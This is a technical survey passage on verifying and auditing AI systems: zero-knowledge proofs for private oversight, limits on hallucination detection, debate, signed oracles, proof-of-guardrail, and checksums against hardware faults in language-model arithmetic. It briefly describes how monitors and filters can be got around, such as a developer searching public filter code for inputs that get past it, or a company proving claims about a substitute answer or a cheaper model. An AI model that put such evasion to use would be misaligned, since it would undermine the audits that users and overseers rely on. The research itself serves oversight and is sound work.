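In formal mathematics, the rules can be strict enough that only correct work is valid. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems submit proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In one task, Lean checks that a number x satisfies a list of identities x = r + qm, which fix its remainder r on division by each m. For example, 23 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 on division by 3, 5 and 7. Changing 23 to 24 breaks all three identities. Every correct submission gets the same result, "accept", so the result doesn't reveal which proof the system found.

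A valid proof of an easier theorem could otherwise pass, so the benchmark's checker also confirms that the submission proves exactly the published statement and relies on no added axioms. It can't verify that the statement captures what somebody wanted to know, and most everyday questions have no such formal version.

The input can also expose a fault. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Either number could be the correct answer to another question, but a program that has both the question and the answer can count one D and reject the pair. All correct pairs pass, so the result is still blind, although the program has to read both texts.

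A question about someone's birthday doesn't contain the date, so checking the answer requires an outside source of truth. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study what that source must provide in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In their setup, a detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the language model produces any falsehoods. They prove that this is impossible for most collections of possible truths if the detector sees only true examples.

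A small example shows why. Suppose the language model produces every whole number, and the true statements are either all the whole numbers or just those up to some unknown limit. An adversary shows the detector 1 repeatedly until it concludes that the limit is 1 and that the model is producing falsehoods. The adversary then shows it 2 until it reaches the same verdict, and continues through all the whole numbers. Every number is true in this case, so the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

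With examples labelled true or false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. Both results assume an unlimited supply of examples and ignore limits on computation, so they do not predict how well any particular detector will perform. They show that adding more correct text may not replace having someone mark the mistakes. The labelled examples can be public, but the finished detector still has to examine the private answer, and its result depends on the answer's meaning.

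### What a verdict reveals

For some faults, such as dangerous advice, the fault is the content itself, so an accurate verdict reveals something about the answer.

Information theory measures how much. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose that 1% of answers are dangerous and a perfect detector flags exactly those. A flag carries log₂(100) = 6.6 bits and silence carries log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits. The average is

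0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits per answer.

The average leak is small because most answers are harmless, as an observer already expected. But when someone's answer is flagged, the observer's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous jumps from 1% to 100%. The average leak can therefore look negligible even though almost all of the exposure falls on a few people.

The table compares this detector with two others at the same 1% base rate. The information is about whether the answer is dangerous.

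| Detector | Chance that a flagged answer is dangerous | Bits when it flags | Average bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| Catches 90%, with false alarms on 1% of safe answers | 48% | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| Blind, flags 1% of all answers | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The blind detector reveals nothing, and its flags are useless. The imperfect detector reveals less than the perfect one, but it flags slightly more people wrongly than correctly.

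This leak is unavoidable if the monitor acts on individual answers, but an auditor who needs only the verdict does not need the rest of the conversation, which may contain thousands of bits about a person's health, work or family. A reasonable standard is that any two conversations with the same verdict should look the same in every record the auditor receives.

Thirty yes-or-no tests can identify one message among a billion if each test halves the remaining possibilities. Somebody therefore has to limit which tests an auditor may request, and how many.

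### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can meet this standard for any test one can write as a computer program. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The confidential data that support the claim are called the witness.

A protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson shows how this can work. Suppose the prover has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, and wants to prove it without showing the map. They repeat these steps:

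1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, for example turning all the reds blue, and seals each region's colour in its own envelope.
2. The verifier chooses one border.
3. The prover opens the two envelopes on either side of it, and the verifier checks that they hold different colours.

An honest prover always passes. The verifier sees only two different colours in random order, which it could have made up without the prover's help. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail. On a map with 100 borders, a cheating prover has at most a 99% chance of passing one round and at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a thousand. In practice, the envelopes are cryptographic commitments, which hide a value and prevent the prover from changing it later.

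Many other claims can be translated into colouring problems. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that every mathematical statement with a conventional proof therefore has a zero-knowledge proof of comparable size. In the paper's example, someone who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could convince the experts while revealing only an upper limit on the proof's length.

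*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can prove a claim about an AI's output without revealing the output. The company publishes cryptographic commitments to its model and to an input, runs the model, and proves that the output came from that model and input. The proof can keep the input and output private and disclose only that the output meets a stated condition. For example, an auditor might ask whether a named safety classifier scored an answer below a set threshold, and receive only a yes or no. The auditor also needs assurance that the committed answer is the one the user received, because the company could otherwise prove its claim about a harmless substitute.

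This makes zero-knowledge proofs the strongest alternative to parity-style checks. A parity check usually needs redundancy added beforehand, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can test ordinary text after it is written, and the verifier doesn't see the text or learn it from the result. The main practical obstacle is cost, which *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates is orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with frontier models.

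The prover still needs the whole witness in readable form. If an AI company is the prover, the company can read the conversation and only the outside auditor cannot. When the user holds the text and the company holds the model, they can use multi-party computation to compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Allen and colleagues note that this alone gives an outsider no proof, though newer protocols let the parties produce one together.

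The test itself may also reveal something about what it checks. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) shows how to prove that a confidential system meets a public specification, but leaves open how much the specification reveals about the system.

### When the test needs a physician or a laboratory

Some tests can't be written as a program. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) give two examples in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* In one, an AI system drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights, based on medical records that the employer should not see. Checking the conclusion takes a physician's judgement about those records. In the other, an AI system designs a drug molecule, and a prospective business partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Checking those properties takes a laboratory test on a physical sample, and anyone with a sample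 can work out the molecule's secret structure.

Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician and the assay as oracles. An oracle is an outside source that a computation can query but cannot reproduce. The claim to be checked is that some confidential witness w exists for which

Dᶠ(x, w) = 1,

where x is the published conclusion, f is the oracle, and D is a test that consults f and accepts or rejects. Both the prover and the verifier can query f, but only the prover has w.

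Earlier work on this kind of oversight mostly aimed to make checking fast. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) does this with a single prover in two settings. One is robust computation, where the output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes those protocols more efficient. Some restriction to special settings is necessary, because *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that, in general, a verifier making far fewer oracle queries than the computation cannot make its chance of accepting a false claim negligible.

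Robustness does little to protect privacy, since a single assay request can reveal the whole molecule. Chiesa and colleagues therefore no longer require the verifier to be fast. They ask whether a slower one could check any such claim privately, and prove that it could not.

The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones with m columns and 2ᵐ rows, one for each possible witness. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the witness is the label of that row. In the drug example, a row is a molecule, a column is an assay, and a zero means that the molecule passed that assay. Anyone who knows the right row can check it with m queries. Finding it without help is infeasible for large m. With 100 columns, a billion queries have less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding an all-zero row.

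Suppose the real table has no such row. A cheating prover picks a label at random, pretends that its row is all zeros, and otherwise follows the honest prover's instructions exactly. Here is a case with three columns, in which the cheat picked row 101:

| Row label | Real table | Table the cheat pretends is real |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
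| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| **101** | **1 0 0** | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The verifier has to reject the claim for the table on the left, where it is false, but would have to accept it if the table on the right were real, because the claim would then be true. The tables differ only in row 101, and the prover sends the same messages in both cases. A verifier that never queries that row gets the same information both times, so it must make the same decision and will be wrong in one case.

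A reliable verifier therefore has to query the witness's row, which requires knowing its label. In the honest case, that label is the secret. Anyone who sees the verifier's side of the exchange can test each row it queried and recover the witness.

The theorem shows that, for large m, three probabilities always sum to more than 0.36: the chance of rejecting a true claim, the chance of accepting a false one, and the chance that somebody can recover a valid witness from the verifier's side. If the first two are 1% each, somebody can recover a witness at least 34% of the time. This rules out more than zero knowledge, because the protocol would fail even if it were allowed to reveal part of the witness.

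The proof has the same structure as the argument about blind checks, in which a valid falsehood and a valid truth gave the monitor the same evidence. Here the verifier can consult an outside source of truth, but this helps only if the verifier asks about the item that the prover wants to hide.

The result shows that no method works for every oracle, but some methods may still work for particular oracles. A physician's judgements are not random bits, and if the relevant medical rules fit in a short table, the employer could ask the physician for the whole table without mentioning any employee. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof could then show that the records satisfy those rules. This approach is harder to apply to the drug example, because nobody can test every possible molecule in advance.

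### Debate does not restore privacy

Debate is a proposed method of overseeing AI in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim before a weaker judge. Assuming one of the two is honest, debate can make checking fast where a single prover cannot, but Chiesa and colleagues show that it does not make checking private.

If both debaters have the witness, the dishonest one can hand it to the judge. If only the debater defending the claim has it, the witness has to stay hidden from the opponent and the judge together, since they may cooperate. One can then treat those two as a single verifier, which would be as reliable as the debate and would learn exactly what the two of them learn, so the single-prover theorem applies. The argument requires an honest opponent that runs in a reasonable time, so it does not cover debates with an opponent of unlimited computing power.

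### Signed answers, and who still sees the question

The verifier has to query the oracle only because it cannot otherwise tell whether an answer is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove this need with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Given a question q, a signed oracle returns an answer a and a signature on the pair (q, a).

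The full list of questions, answers and signatures would convince the verifier, but the questions may contain the secret. The prover therefore keeps the list private and proves in zero knowledge that there is a witness and a list of signed answers such that the test accepts and every signature is valid. Checking signatures is ordinary computation, so standard proof methods apply. The verifier contacts the oracle only once, to get the public key.

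This works for every oracle-aided computation, given a standard assumption about hash functions, and the verifier's work grows slowly with the length of the computation. A cheater may pass one run of the basic protocol about three times in four. Repeating the protocol 128 times reduces that chance to about one in 10¹⁶.

Someone still has to see the secret content. The physician sees the medical questions, and the laboratory sees the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues state that the signer must sign only genuine answers and keep both the signing key and the questions private. A dishonest laboratory could sign false results for a client, and the proof would hide the evidence along with the molecule. For a database or a software model, trusted hardware could do the signing, but anyone relying on the proof would then have to trust the hardware and whoever runs it.

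The arrangement is most attractive when the signer already holds the data. Allen and colleagues describe privacy-preserving oracles that let a customer prove to a lender that her bank's website shows her credit score is above 700, without revealing anything else. The bank already has the score, so it learns nothing new from the request.

However, most websites do not sign their pages. The encryption that protects a web connection relies on a key shared between the site and the customer, so the customer could forge a page without a third party noticing. Some systems fetch the page inside trusted hardware to prevent this. Others split the customer's key between the customer and the checking service, so neither can forge a page alone. Companies already offer both kinds, though Allen and colleagues consider only the hardware version practical for computations as large as those in AI.

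### A correct computation can give a false answer

A signature shows who gave an answer, and a proof of computation shows how a program produced it, but neither shows that the answer is true. As Allen and colleagues put it, an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it is raining.

The same gap affects proofs about safety filters. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves to users that an AI agent's reply passed through a particular public filter. The agent and filter run in a protected area of a processor, which signs a record of the filter's code and the reply. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the filter's code and all 100 attempts to alter a reply. But the filters made mistakes on test data, and a dishonest developer could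 study the public code to find inputs that get past the filter. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

When DeepSeek-V3 gives the wrong date, 03-07, for Kalai's birthday, a sound zero-knowledge proof could still establish that the model gave that answer to that question using exactly the published weights.

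## Fault-injection tests of checksums on a model's arithmetic

A language model does billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes, and a hardware fault can change any of the numbers. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the chip raises no error signal. Memory chips usually have error-correcting codes, but the circuits that do the arithmetic often have no protection of this kind. These circuits are also the part of an AI system where a syndrome-like check fits best, because most of their work is matrix multiplication, and every correct product satisfies a simple rule, whatever the numbers mean.

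### Checking a product by its sums

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, check a matrix product C = AB by computing its column sums in two ways. One is to sum each column of C, and the other is to sum each column of A and multiply the resulting row by B. In exact arithmetic the two results agree, because adding rows before a multiplication gives the same total as adding them afterwards.

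If A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], with semicolons separating rows, their product is C = [19 22; 43 50], which has column sums (62, 72). Multiplying the column sums of A, (4, 6), by B gives (4×5 + 6×7, 4×6 + 6×8), which is also (62, 72). For n×n matrices, the check takes a number of steps proportional to n², while the usual method of multiplication takes about n³.

The residual is the difference between the two answers. If a fault changes 19 to 20, the residual is (1, 0), which shows that the error is in the first column. If the fault also changes 43 to 42, the column residual returns to zero. Huang and Abraham therefore also check the product's row sums, using the row sums of B.

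| Faulty product | Column residual | Row residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [20 22; 43 50] | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Detected and located |
| [20 22; 42 50] | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | Detected by the rows only |
| [20 21; 42 51] | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |

The missed fault changes four entries at the corners of a rectangle. Huang and Abraham prove that no smaller change can pass both sets of checks, so the code has distance four. It can correct any single wrong entry and detect any two or three.

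The residual has the same property as Hamming's syndrome. Write the faulty product as AB + E, and let 1ᵀ be a row of ones. Then

1ᵀ(AB + E) − (1ᵀA)B = 1ᵀE.

In exact arithmetic, the data cancel out of the residual, leaving only the error. Every fault-free multiplication therefore gives zero, which reveals nothing about the data. When a fault occurs, the error itself can depend on the data, as with the stuck relay in Hamming's code. For example, flipping the lowest binary digit turns 19 into 18 but 22 into 23, so the sign of the residual reveals that digit.

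Weighted sums can locate an error using the rows alone. Suppose the second entry in the first row changes from 22 to 25. The row's sum is then 3 too high, which is the size of the error. A second sum, which counts the first entry once and the second entry twice, is 6 too high. Dividing 6 by 3 gives the error's position, 2. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, extend this to eight weighted sums per row, enough to find and correct up to four errors in each row. Their method is for models that run on 8-bit integers, where the arithmetic is exact. On an NVIDIA H100 processor, it detected every fault they injected, across seven kinds of fault and four matrix sizes. However, repeating the whole multiplication was faster than repairing it in every configuration they tried, so locating the error is mainly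 useful for identifying a failing device.

### Random check vectors

For any fixed set of checksums, some errors cancel in every sum, and someone who knows the weights used in the sums can construct such an error. A method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 avoids this by choosing the check at random after the product is complete. To check whether AB = C, the checker draws a column r of random zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them.

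A wrong product passes at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the argument in brief. Let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in row j and column k. The j-th entry of Dr is that number times the k-th digit of r, plus a part that does not involve that digit. At most one of the digit's two possible values can therefore make the j-th entry of Dr zero.

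The rectangle of errors in the table reaches this limit. It passes if r is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and fails if r is (1, 0) or (0, 1). Twenty independent draws of r would reduce its chance of passing to less than one in a million.

Drawing random numbers from a larger set lowers the chance of a miss faster. In a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values, that chance is at most one divided by the number of values. Napolean and colleagues use three random points in a field of about 2⁶¹ values and prove a miss rate of at most 2⁻¹⁴¹ for matrices with 16,384 columns. The check took 49% as long as the multiplication at that size and 11% as long at 65,536 columns. In a medical language model, their full system eliminated all the silent corruption they observed but reduced throughput by 30%.

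The saving disappears when one factor is a single column, because checking a matrix-vector product this way takes about as much work as computing it again (*Maverick*, 2026). When a language model generates text for one user, most of the work consists of such products. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that a server can combine several users' requests into a full matrix. Napolean and colleagues also store the product of the fixed weights and the random vector and reuse it, which made the check 6.4 times as fast for one matrix-vector shape. Reuse doesn't weaken the check against random hardware faults, but it removes protection against an adversary who learns the vector.

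The result of these checks is content-blind, but the machine that runs them needs A, B and C in readable form. In a language model, one factor usually holds the model's weights and the other holds numbers computed from the user's text. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes the same point about outside auditors, who can't run Freivalds' check on secret weights with only a cryptographic commitment to them.

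### Rounding and the choice of threshold

Many models use floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the digits. The common format bfloat16 stores all three in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. With so few digits, the order of addition can change the rounded sum. For example, if every result is rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

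The two ways of computing a checksum add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding makes them disagree slightly even on perfect hardware. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) estimates the size of this disagreement, called the residual, from the means and variances of the matrix rows. The raw residual therefore reveals a little about the data. Reporting only whether it exceeds a threshold reveals much less. If the false-alarm rate is below one in a million for every input, the probability of an alarm differs by less than one in a million between any two fault-free inputs.

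The classical threshold is Ku, where K is the number of products that go into each entry and u is the format's relative rounding error. Its proof requires Ku to be at most 0.01. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) considers K = 4,096, for which Ku is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16. The classical threshold therefore has no justification in bfloat16.

Khosla instead measured the rounding error by running 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random matrices on one GPU, which produced about 80 million residuals, one per row. To put them on a common scale, Khosla divided each residual by the row's sum recomputed with the absolute values of the numbers in A and B. A fault in C cannot change that divisor, so it cannot make the scaled residual look small by inflating it.

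The aim was at most one false alarm in a million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows, so the false-alarm rate per row has to be about one in four billion, which is too rare to observe in 80 million samples. Khosla therefore fitted a standard curve for extreme values to the largest 1% of residuals and extrapolated to estimate the threshold. Using only the largest 0.1% gave a threshold 6% higher, so the estimate did not depend much on that choice.

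Khosla then flipped bits in finished products, with 200 tests for each combination:

| Bits flipped | One flip | Two flips | Four flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper exponent | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| Lower exponent | 69% | 90% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Upper mantissa | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Lower mantissa | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting data, Khosla set a pass mark of 90% for single exponent flips. The check caught 304 of 400 (76%), so it failed. It caught none of the 600 samples with flips in the lower mantissa.

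The sizes of the numbers explain most of this. For Khosla's matrices, the check flags a row only when its sum is off by more than about 13, while a typical entry of C has a magnitude of about 21. Reversing a sign changes an entry by twice its magnitude, so the check catches it unless the entry is small. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 can make a number enormous, but flipping one from 1 to 0 only shrinks it, so the error is no larger than the entry itself. A lower-mantissa flip changes an entry by at most about 3%, which is well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would cause constant false alarms.

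Khosla made two mistakes that caused faults to be missed. An early version added all the row residuals into a single number, which discarded the evidence of faults, and it missed all 1,800 samples with sign or mantissa flips. Checking the rows separately caught 155 of 200 single sign flips in the same set-up. In a later version, some exponent flips produced residuals that were not finite numbers. The program's comparison of these residuals with the threshold returned "false", so it counted some of the most extreme faults as misses until an audit found the error.

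Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, calls it circular to set a tolerance by copying the measured error of a particular implementation. The objection has some force against Khosla's approach, because a small constant defect in the GPU used for calibration would raise the threshold and then pass the test. Calibrating on several chips would reduce this problem. Veit would derive the tolerance from the number format and the operation, but the classical derivation of that kind fails here. Khosla used one model of GPU and random matrices, so the false-alarm rate on the activations of a real language model is still unknown.

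Gao and colleagues' thresholds are still 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error in bfloat16. They report catching every flip in the top five exponent bits, while Khosla's test missed 17% of single flips in the top four. The two tests used different matrices and thresholds, so the results don't show how often such flips go undetected in practice. The clearest improvement is to run the check before the final rounding. Many chips add up products in 32-bit precision and round to 16 bits only at the end. Checking the 32-bit sums makes the test about 1,000 times more sensitive, but requires changing the multiplication program. Gao and colleagues' version slowed multiplication on Huawei's Ascend chips by 12% on average.

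### Faults injected into whole models

A simpler check flags only numbers that are too large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no entry of AB can exceed the length of the longest row of A times the length of the longest column of B. In the example above, these lengths are 5 and 10, so no entry can exceed 50. The check therefore catches an error that changes 50 to 51 but misses one that changes 19 to 20. In exact arithmetic every correct product passes, so this result also reveals nothing about which correct product was computed.

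*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) compared this limit with Gao and colleagues' checksums. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Falcon3 and Llama 3) each answered 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 reading questions. In each run, the researchers flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 nearby outputs of one layer, either while the model read the prompt or while it wrote the answer. They then compared the model's text with that of a fault-free run.

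On average, the simple limit was 99% as effective as the checksums at detecting faults. Neither method raised a false alarm in any fault-free run. The checksums added about 6–13% to the running time, while the limit added less than 5%, and almost nothing on the two larger models in the timing tests. At the largest batch size, though, the checksums added only slightly more time than the limit.

The 99% is relative to the checksums, which also missed some faults, including some that changed the text. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the two methods perform similarly because both allow a wide margin. A precise equation loses much of its advantage over a crude limit when the engineer has to ignore small differences because of rounding.

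The results were different for Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router decides which of several sub-networks, or experts, process each word. In the router, the limit kept only 55% of the checksums' detection ability. A small error there can change which expert ranks highest while leaving every number within its normal range. The researchers also think the checksum's threshold may be tighter in the router, because it has only eight outputs to add up.

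Some errors also outlast the multiplication that produced them. A language model stores intermediate values for the words it has already processed in a key-value cache and reads them again for each new word. If a corrupted value enters the cache, later multiplications compute correct products from it, so their checksums pass. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned the cache off, fewer faults changed the text.

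### Which faults change the answer

Most single bit flips do little harm. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one flip per run into three models on thirteen tasks, covering reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. They mostly flipped random bits and counted wrong answers, and accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. Napolean and colleagues instead flipped a high-order bit and counted any change in wording. In their tests, one flip changed the text of 85% of answers that had been correct.

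The effect of a flip depends heavily on the bit's position. In float16, a format with fewer exponent bits than bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit reduced one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%, while flips in any other position left it above 80%. The most harmful flips often produce the largest residuals, which makes them easier for checksums to detect.

The damage also depended on when the fault occurred. On multiple-choice questions, the first word of the output is usually the answer, so a fault while the model was producing it did the most damage and later faults did almost none. In longer answers, a few steps seemed to be critical. When the researchers injected 100 faults at each of several steps in solving one mathematics problem, accuracy fell by up to ten points at two steps and barely changed at the others. They suspect that the critical steps produce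 words the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation.

The evidence conflicts on which layers are most fragile. Huang, Di and Li find that errors in early and middle layers tend to fade as later layers process them, while errors in the last three or four layers pass through too few layers to fade. Xie and colleagues find early layers slightly more fragile. The results might differ because Xie and colleagues injected errors at a set rate into integer arithmetic, while Huang, Di and Li flipped one floating-point bit during the step that produced the first word.

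Both studies identify the "down projection" as a weak point. This multiplication reduces a layer's expanded set of internal values to its usual size. Huang, Di and Li attribute the weakness to this compression, which concentrates errors in fewer numbers. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the normalisation that follows, which rescales all the values by their overall spread, so one huge error distorts all of them. Neither study separates the effects of the two causes.

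Engineers can use these patterns to save computation. Huang, Di and Li put checksums only on multiplications that keep or reduce the number of values. These checksums covered about 31% of the matrix arithmetic and prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from faults. They estimated the added computation by counting operations and did not time a full implementation.

Xie and colleagues instead check the arithmetic but correct only the errors likely to matter. Because their checksums use integers, they don't have to allow for rounding and can set the threshold by how much error the model tolerates. The most fragile parts of the model tolerate many small errors but not a few large ones. Other parts tolerate either, and suffer most from a moderate number of medium-sized errors. A single total can't distinguish these cases, so the circuit also estimates how many errors exceed a given size.

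The design was tested on a simulated chip running at reduced voltage, which saves energy but causes more arithmetic errors. Errors in one part of a small model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The extra circuits increased area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%. An alarm from such a system means something different from a nonzero syndrome, because the system is designed to ignore errors its designers consider harmless.

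### Faults during training

A fault during training can change the weights that a model uses for every later answer. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults throughout the training of small language models and measured both the largest immediate effect and the effect that remained at the end. The faults with the largest immediate effects were often not the ones whose effects lasted.

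Faults in the queries and keys did the most lasting damage of any in the forward pass, in which the model processes text. Queries and keys are numbers that determine how much weight the model gives each word when processing another. Faults in them barely changed the loss, the measure of error tracked during training, but steered later updates in the wrong direction. Faults in most other places caused a larger but temporary jump in the loss.

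Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice. To avoid storing both copies, they reduce each to two 64-bit fingerprints. The first fingerprint records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even, so it is a set of parity checks. The second also mixes in each number's position so that errors are less likely to cancel out. Whether the fingerprints match does not depend on the data, although the fingerprints themselves do. A permanent defect that spoiled both computations in the same way would go unnoticed.

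For the rest of the forward pass, they compare how much the values grow on each of six processors. A processor that departs sharply from the others triggers an alarm, and the system repeats the step. The share of faults detected rose with the number of corrupted values:

| Model | 10 values | 1,000 values | 100,000 values | False alarms in 814 fault-free steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 43% | 84% | 86% | 1 |
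| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 69% | 78% | 0 |

The double computation caught every fault in the queries and keys. Detection improved with fault size, mostly because of the comparison between processors, which depends on a threshold. Some faults stayed hidden at any size. The system missed 45 faults at each of the three levels in the attention weights, which the model computes from the queries and keys.

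Despite these misses, the protected models finished training with almost the same loss as fault-free ones. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, the unprotected runs broke down completely. At ten values per fault, most of the benefit came from scaling, which doesn't detect errors. In the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, the system multiplies the numbers by 2¹⁵, then divides them by the same factor before the update. Larger numbers have more ones in their exponents, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. The full system added 1.65% to the time per training step for the Llama model and 6.76% for Qwen.

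### Errors that pass every checksum

A checksum tests whether C is the product of the A and B that the processor used, so it does not detect when the server has loaded the wrong weights. Suppose B is [5 6; 7 9] instead of [5 6; 7 8]. The product is then [19 24; 43 54], with column sums (62, 78). Multiplying the column sums of A, (4, 6), by the wrong B also gives (62, 78), so the residual is zero.

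A checksum computed before the weights are damaged can catch some of these errors. If the engineer stored the row sums of the correct B, which are 11 and 15, the product should have row sums of 41 and 93. The actual sums are 43 and 97, which reveals the damage. The check does not stop a company from running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, because the company can compute new sums for the cheaper model's weights.

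Checksums also miss errors in the input. If a software bug attaches one customer's question to another customer's account, or drops a sentence from the prompt, the processor still correctly multiplies the numbers it receives, so the sums agree. And if a model has learned the wrong birthday for someone, the hardware can compute that date without an arithmetic error, with a residual no larger than for the right date.

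## Tests of redundancy added in advance to queries and generated text

The checksums on a matrix product work because multiplication is linear, but a whole language model is not linear, and the text it writes follows no fixed equation. An engineer can still add redundancy to the queries by sending extra ones that mix the originals, or to the text by steering the random choices the model makes as it writes.

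### Sending the sum of two queries

Suppose a company runs the same computation f on three servers. It sends the query X₁ to the first, X₂ to the second and the sum X₁ + X₂ to the third. This is the simplest form of coded computation. If f doubles its input and the queries are 3 and 5, the answers are 6, 10 and 16. Any two of them predict the third, so the company can fill in an answer that arrives late or not at all. If all three arrive, it can also test whether

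f(X₁ + X₂) − f(X₁) − f(X₂) = 0.

A nonzero result shows that at least one server is wrong but not which one. For a linear f, correct answers give zero for every pair of queries, so the check is content-blind.

The scheme doesn't work when the servers square their queries. The correct answers to 3, 5 and 8 are 9, 25 and 64, but 9 + 25 is 34, so the check fails even when every server is right. The gap of 30 is 2X₁X₂, so anyone who sees the check's result learns the product of two private queries. Neural networks have the same problem because they alternate matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

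*Parity Models* (Kosaian, Rashmi and Venkataraman, 2019) keeps the sum but replaces the third server's copy of the deployed model F with a parity model, a separate neural network trained to turn X₁ + X₂ into F(X₁) + F(X₂). For images, the sum adds the two pictures pixel by pixel. If F(X₁) is missing, the system estimates it by subtracting F(X₂) from the parity model's output. The parity model has the same architecture as the deployed one, so it should take about as long to run. An earlier design used neural networks to combine the queries and recover the missing answer, and these could take seven times as long to run as the model they protected.

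One parity server can cover a group of k queries, so the extra hardware is 50% for k = 2 and 25% for k = 4, compared with 100% for running everything twice. Kosaian and colleagues tested the method on classifying images from five datasets, recognizing spoken commands and drawing boxes around birds in photographs. In the classification tasks with k = 2, the estimated answers were at most 6.5 percentage points less accurate than the missing ones would have been. Answers were harder to separate in larger groups. With up to 10% of answers missing in one image test, overall accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points for k = 2 and 4.1 points for k = 4. The loss was greater for the boxes around birds, whose average overlap with the correct box fell from 0.945 to 0.674.

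Kosaian and colleagues built the system to replace missing answers, and its decoder runs only when one is missing. Using it to detect wrong answers would require comparing all three outputs, which disagree somewhat even without a fault because the parity model only approximates the sum. The operator would have to set a threshold for acceptable disagreement, as with rounding errors in checksums, and the amount of disagreement would again depend on the queries.

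### Finding the wrong server

*ApproxIFER* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2021) avoids training a second model. It fits a smooth curve through K queries placed at fixed positions, then sends each server the curve's value at a different new position. Each server runs the ordinary model on this value, which is a mixture of all K queries. If the model responds smoothly to changes in its input, the servers' correct outputs lie near a second curve. The system fits this curve and evaluates it at the original positions to estimate the K answers.

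A wrong answer lies off the curve. To find it, the system looks for two polynomials P and Q that satisfy P(β) = yQ(β) at every server's position β, where y is that server's answer. At the correct answers, P/Q follows the curve. At a wrong answer, the equation can still hold if P and Q are both zero, so the system flags the servers where Q is closest to zero as suspect. An image classifier gives a score for each possible label. The system repeats the search for each score and takes a majority vote of the results.

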